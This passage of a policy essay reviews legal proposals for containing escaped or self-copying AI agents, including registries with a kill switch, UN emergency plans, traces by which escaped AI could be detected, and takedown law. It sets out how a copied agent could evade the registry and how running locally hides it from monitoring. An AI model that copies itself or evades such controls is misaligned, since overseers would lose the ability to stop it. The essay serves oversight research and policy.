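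Salib and Goldstein want legislators to act before moderately powerful AI arrives, and think the best time may be as soon as AI systems can use the rights to their own benefit. They see little danger in acting too early, because they expect people to unite to withdraw the rights if an AI did something terrible. That seems optimistic if AI systems had by then become employers, customers and business partners. Their proposal is a good subject for research, including small trials with limited budgets, but not yet for legislation. States that ban AI personhood would have to repeal or amend the ban before adopting the plan.

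### Registering every copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping AI agents as legal objects and tying each one to a person or company. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would connect a public registry to monitoring software. Each registered agent would have a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that a computer can apply. The software would check the agent's actions against those terms and against the law in force at that moment. The agent's authority to act could be revoked, which the paper describes as a legal kill switch.

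Blycha and colleagues count an agent's copy of itself as another agent. Suppose the travel agency registers its booking agent with permission to spend up to €5,000 a day on hotel rooms. When the agent pays for a room, the hotel's software checks the registry and finds the agency's name. If the agent then copies itself to another company's server, the copy has no entry in the registry. Blycha and colleagues want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy, with organisations admitting only registered agents. If banks and cloud companies followed that rule, the copy could not make payments or rent computing power.

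Having businesses refuse to deal with the copy is better than a registry that relies on agents to register themselves, because nobody has to find the copy or persuade it to cooperate. AI models in AISI's 2025 tests failed the identity check completely, which suggests that such refusals can work, at least until models learn to get past them.

An agent proves its identity with a secret key. If the key is an ordinary file, a copy of the agent can use it to pass for the original. To prevent this, the key would have to stay inside a chip that doesn't release it, and the registry would need to detect when an agent seemed to be active in two places at once. A copy could also get around the registry by using cryptocurrency, paying a person to register it, or renting a server in a country that had not joined.

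Registration could also become too burdensome. A company with 200 agents, each starting 50 temporary helpers a day, would have to register 10,000 agents daily. A better rule would cover all the helpers on one account with a single entry and require a new entry only when a copy moved to a computer outside that account, where the operator might lose the ability to stop it.

The biggest gap is programs that steal the computers they run on, as the Toronto worm did. Such a program would not slow down even if every bank in the world refused to serve it. Registration would work better against a self-funding program like Lucy, though it might also push such programs towards crime, as Ball fears a total ban would.

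Legislators could adopt one part of the plan now by requiring anyone who lets an AI agent open an account, make payments or rent computing power to name a responsible person. This would extend the identity checks that banks already do, and it would help victims of ordinary fraud. The full system needs trials first. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and testing in practice among their open questions.

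### Plans for an emergency

Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore wants governments to agree in advance on what to do if a superintelligent AI escapes. In a TIME article, summarised in the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he calls for a framework backed by the United Nations. It would set out warning signs, the events that trigger a crisis response, ways to shut the AI down, and a single authorised channel for communicating with it. Truby also considers how negotiations with such an AI might work and who could legitimately speak for humanity. He bases his case for cooperation on existing principles of international law, such as the duty of states to prevent harm across their borders.

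The single channel, meant to stop a clever AI from playing governments and companies off against each other, is the weakest part. An AI with internet access could write to anyone, and some people would answer. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could also veto a binding order to shut down its own data centres. Governments don't need a law to decide who would speak for them, and a plan for negotiating with a superintelligence needs research before anyone could write sensible rules.

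The other parts don't depend on superintelligence, and they have precedents. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. A similar agreement on escaped AI could name an office in each country that answers at any hour. Many countries already have such contacts for cybercrime under the Budapest Convention of 2001.

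Sweden could detect the accident because radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it. An AI copy is harder to notice. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, list 12 kinds of trace that an AI outside human control might leave. One is a mismatch between an agent's skill and its goal, such as using the methods of a state intelligence service for something trivial. They think the most reliable trace is network traffic to the few large companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning.

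That method works best on agents that are comparatively easy to stop, because the company can cut them off. A copy that carries its own weights does not need to contact the company, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see much less of an AI running entirely on local machines. They propose an international monitoring network, independent of AI developers, which charities could fund now without any new law. Nobody has tested their methods on a real escape, because none has been confirmed.

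Once somebody has found the copies, they have to be removed quickly. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold during a month's wait for a foreign court order, but only by about a quarter during a day's wait. Police have coordinated removals before. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, and later used those servers to send out a program that removed the infection. A self-sufficient AI might have no central servers to take over, so investigators would need access to each infected machine or help from the companies that connect it to the internet.

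A law could allow an agency to remove a named program from privately owned computers for 72 hours, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. The agency would have to tell the owners, pay for any damage it caused, and publish a report. To act abroad, it would need standing agreements under which other governments carried out the same removal on their own territory. Governments may use such a power against software they dislike, so the statute should cover only programs that spread without the computer owners' permission.

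This kind of emergency law is worth passing now because it would be just as useful against a conventional worm, and legislators could write it without deciding whether the program has goals or how intelligent it is. A broad power to shut down data centres is harder to justify now, since hospitals and payment systems depend on them and the copies might be running elsewhere.

### Research that needs no forecast

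Kolt thinks it prudent to study how superintelligence would affect law without first settling when it will arrive. He acknowledges compelling reasons to doubt whether anyone can or should build it. But some of the legal problems he describes begin with agents already on sale, and they would become more serious as agents became more capable and less closely supervised.

Kolt gives the example of a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. One agent might make a contract to buy market data, then go to court if the seller doesn't deliver. Kolt calls agents in this position "consumers" of law. Today the start-up would be a party to the contract and could bring the case itself. If the founder died and the agents carried on, the seller might not know whom to sue or who could cancel the order.

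Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law. They can already draft legislation and write opinions like a judge's. An AI that helped draft the rules for its own supervision could weaken them in ways that busy legislators would miss. He thinks people and AI may eventually reshape the legal system together, and he wants researchers to find ways to design AI that follows the law and respects the values behind it.

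None of this needs legislation yet. Alexander and Caviola suggest that government committees, universities and think tanks study legal status for AI and test narrow versions of it on a small scale. Such research doesn't commit anyone to a definition of superintelligence, and it costs very little compared with a ban or a licensing system.

Some of the work is ordinary legal research. For example, when a British company is dissolved, its remaining property normally passes to the Crown. If an AI developer were dissolved while copies of its model were still spreading, the British state might inherit whatever rights the company had in the model. The Crown can refuse such property, and owning the rights would not shut down the copies. But if the government were trying to remove the model, it would be useful to know in advance whether it would also own those rights.
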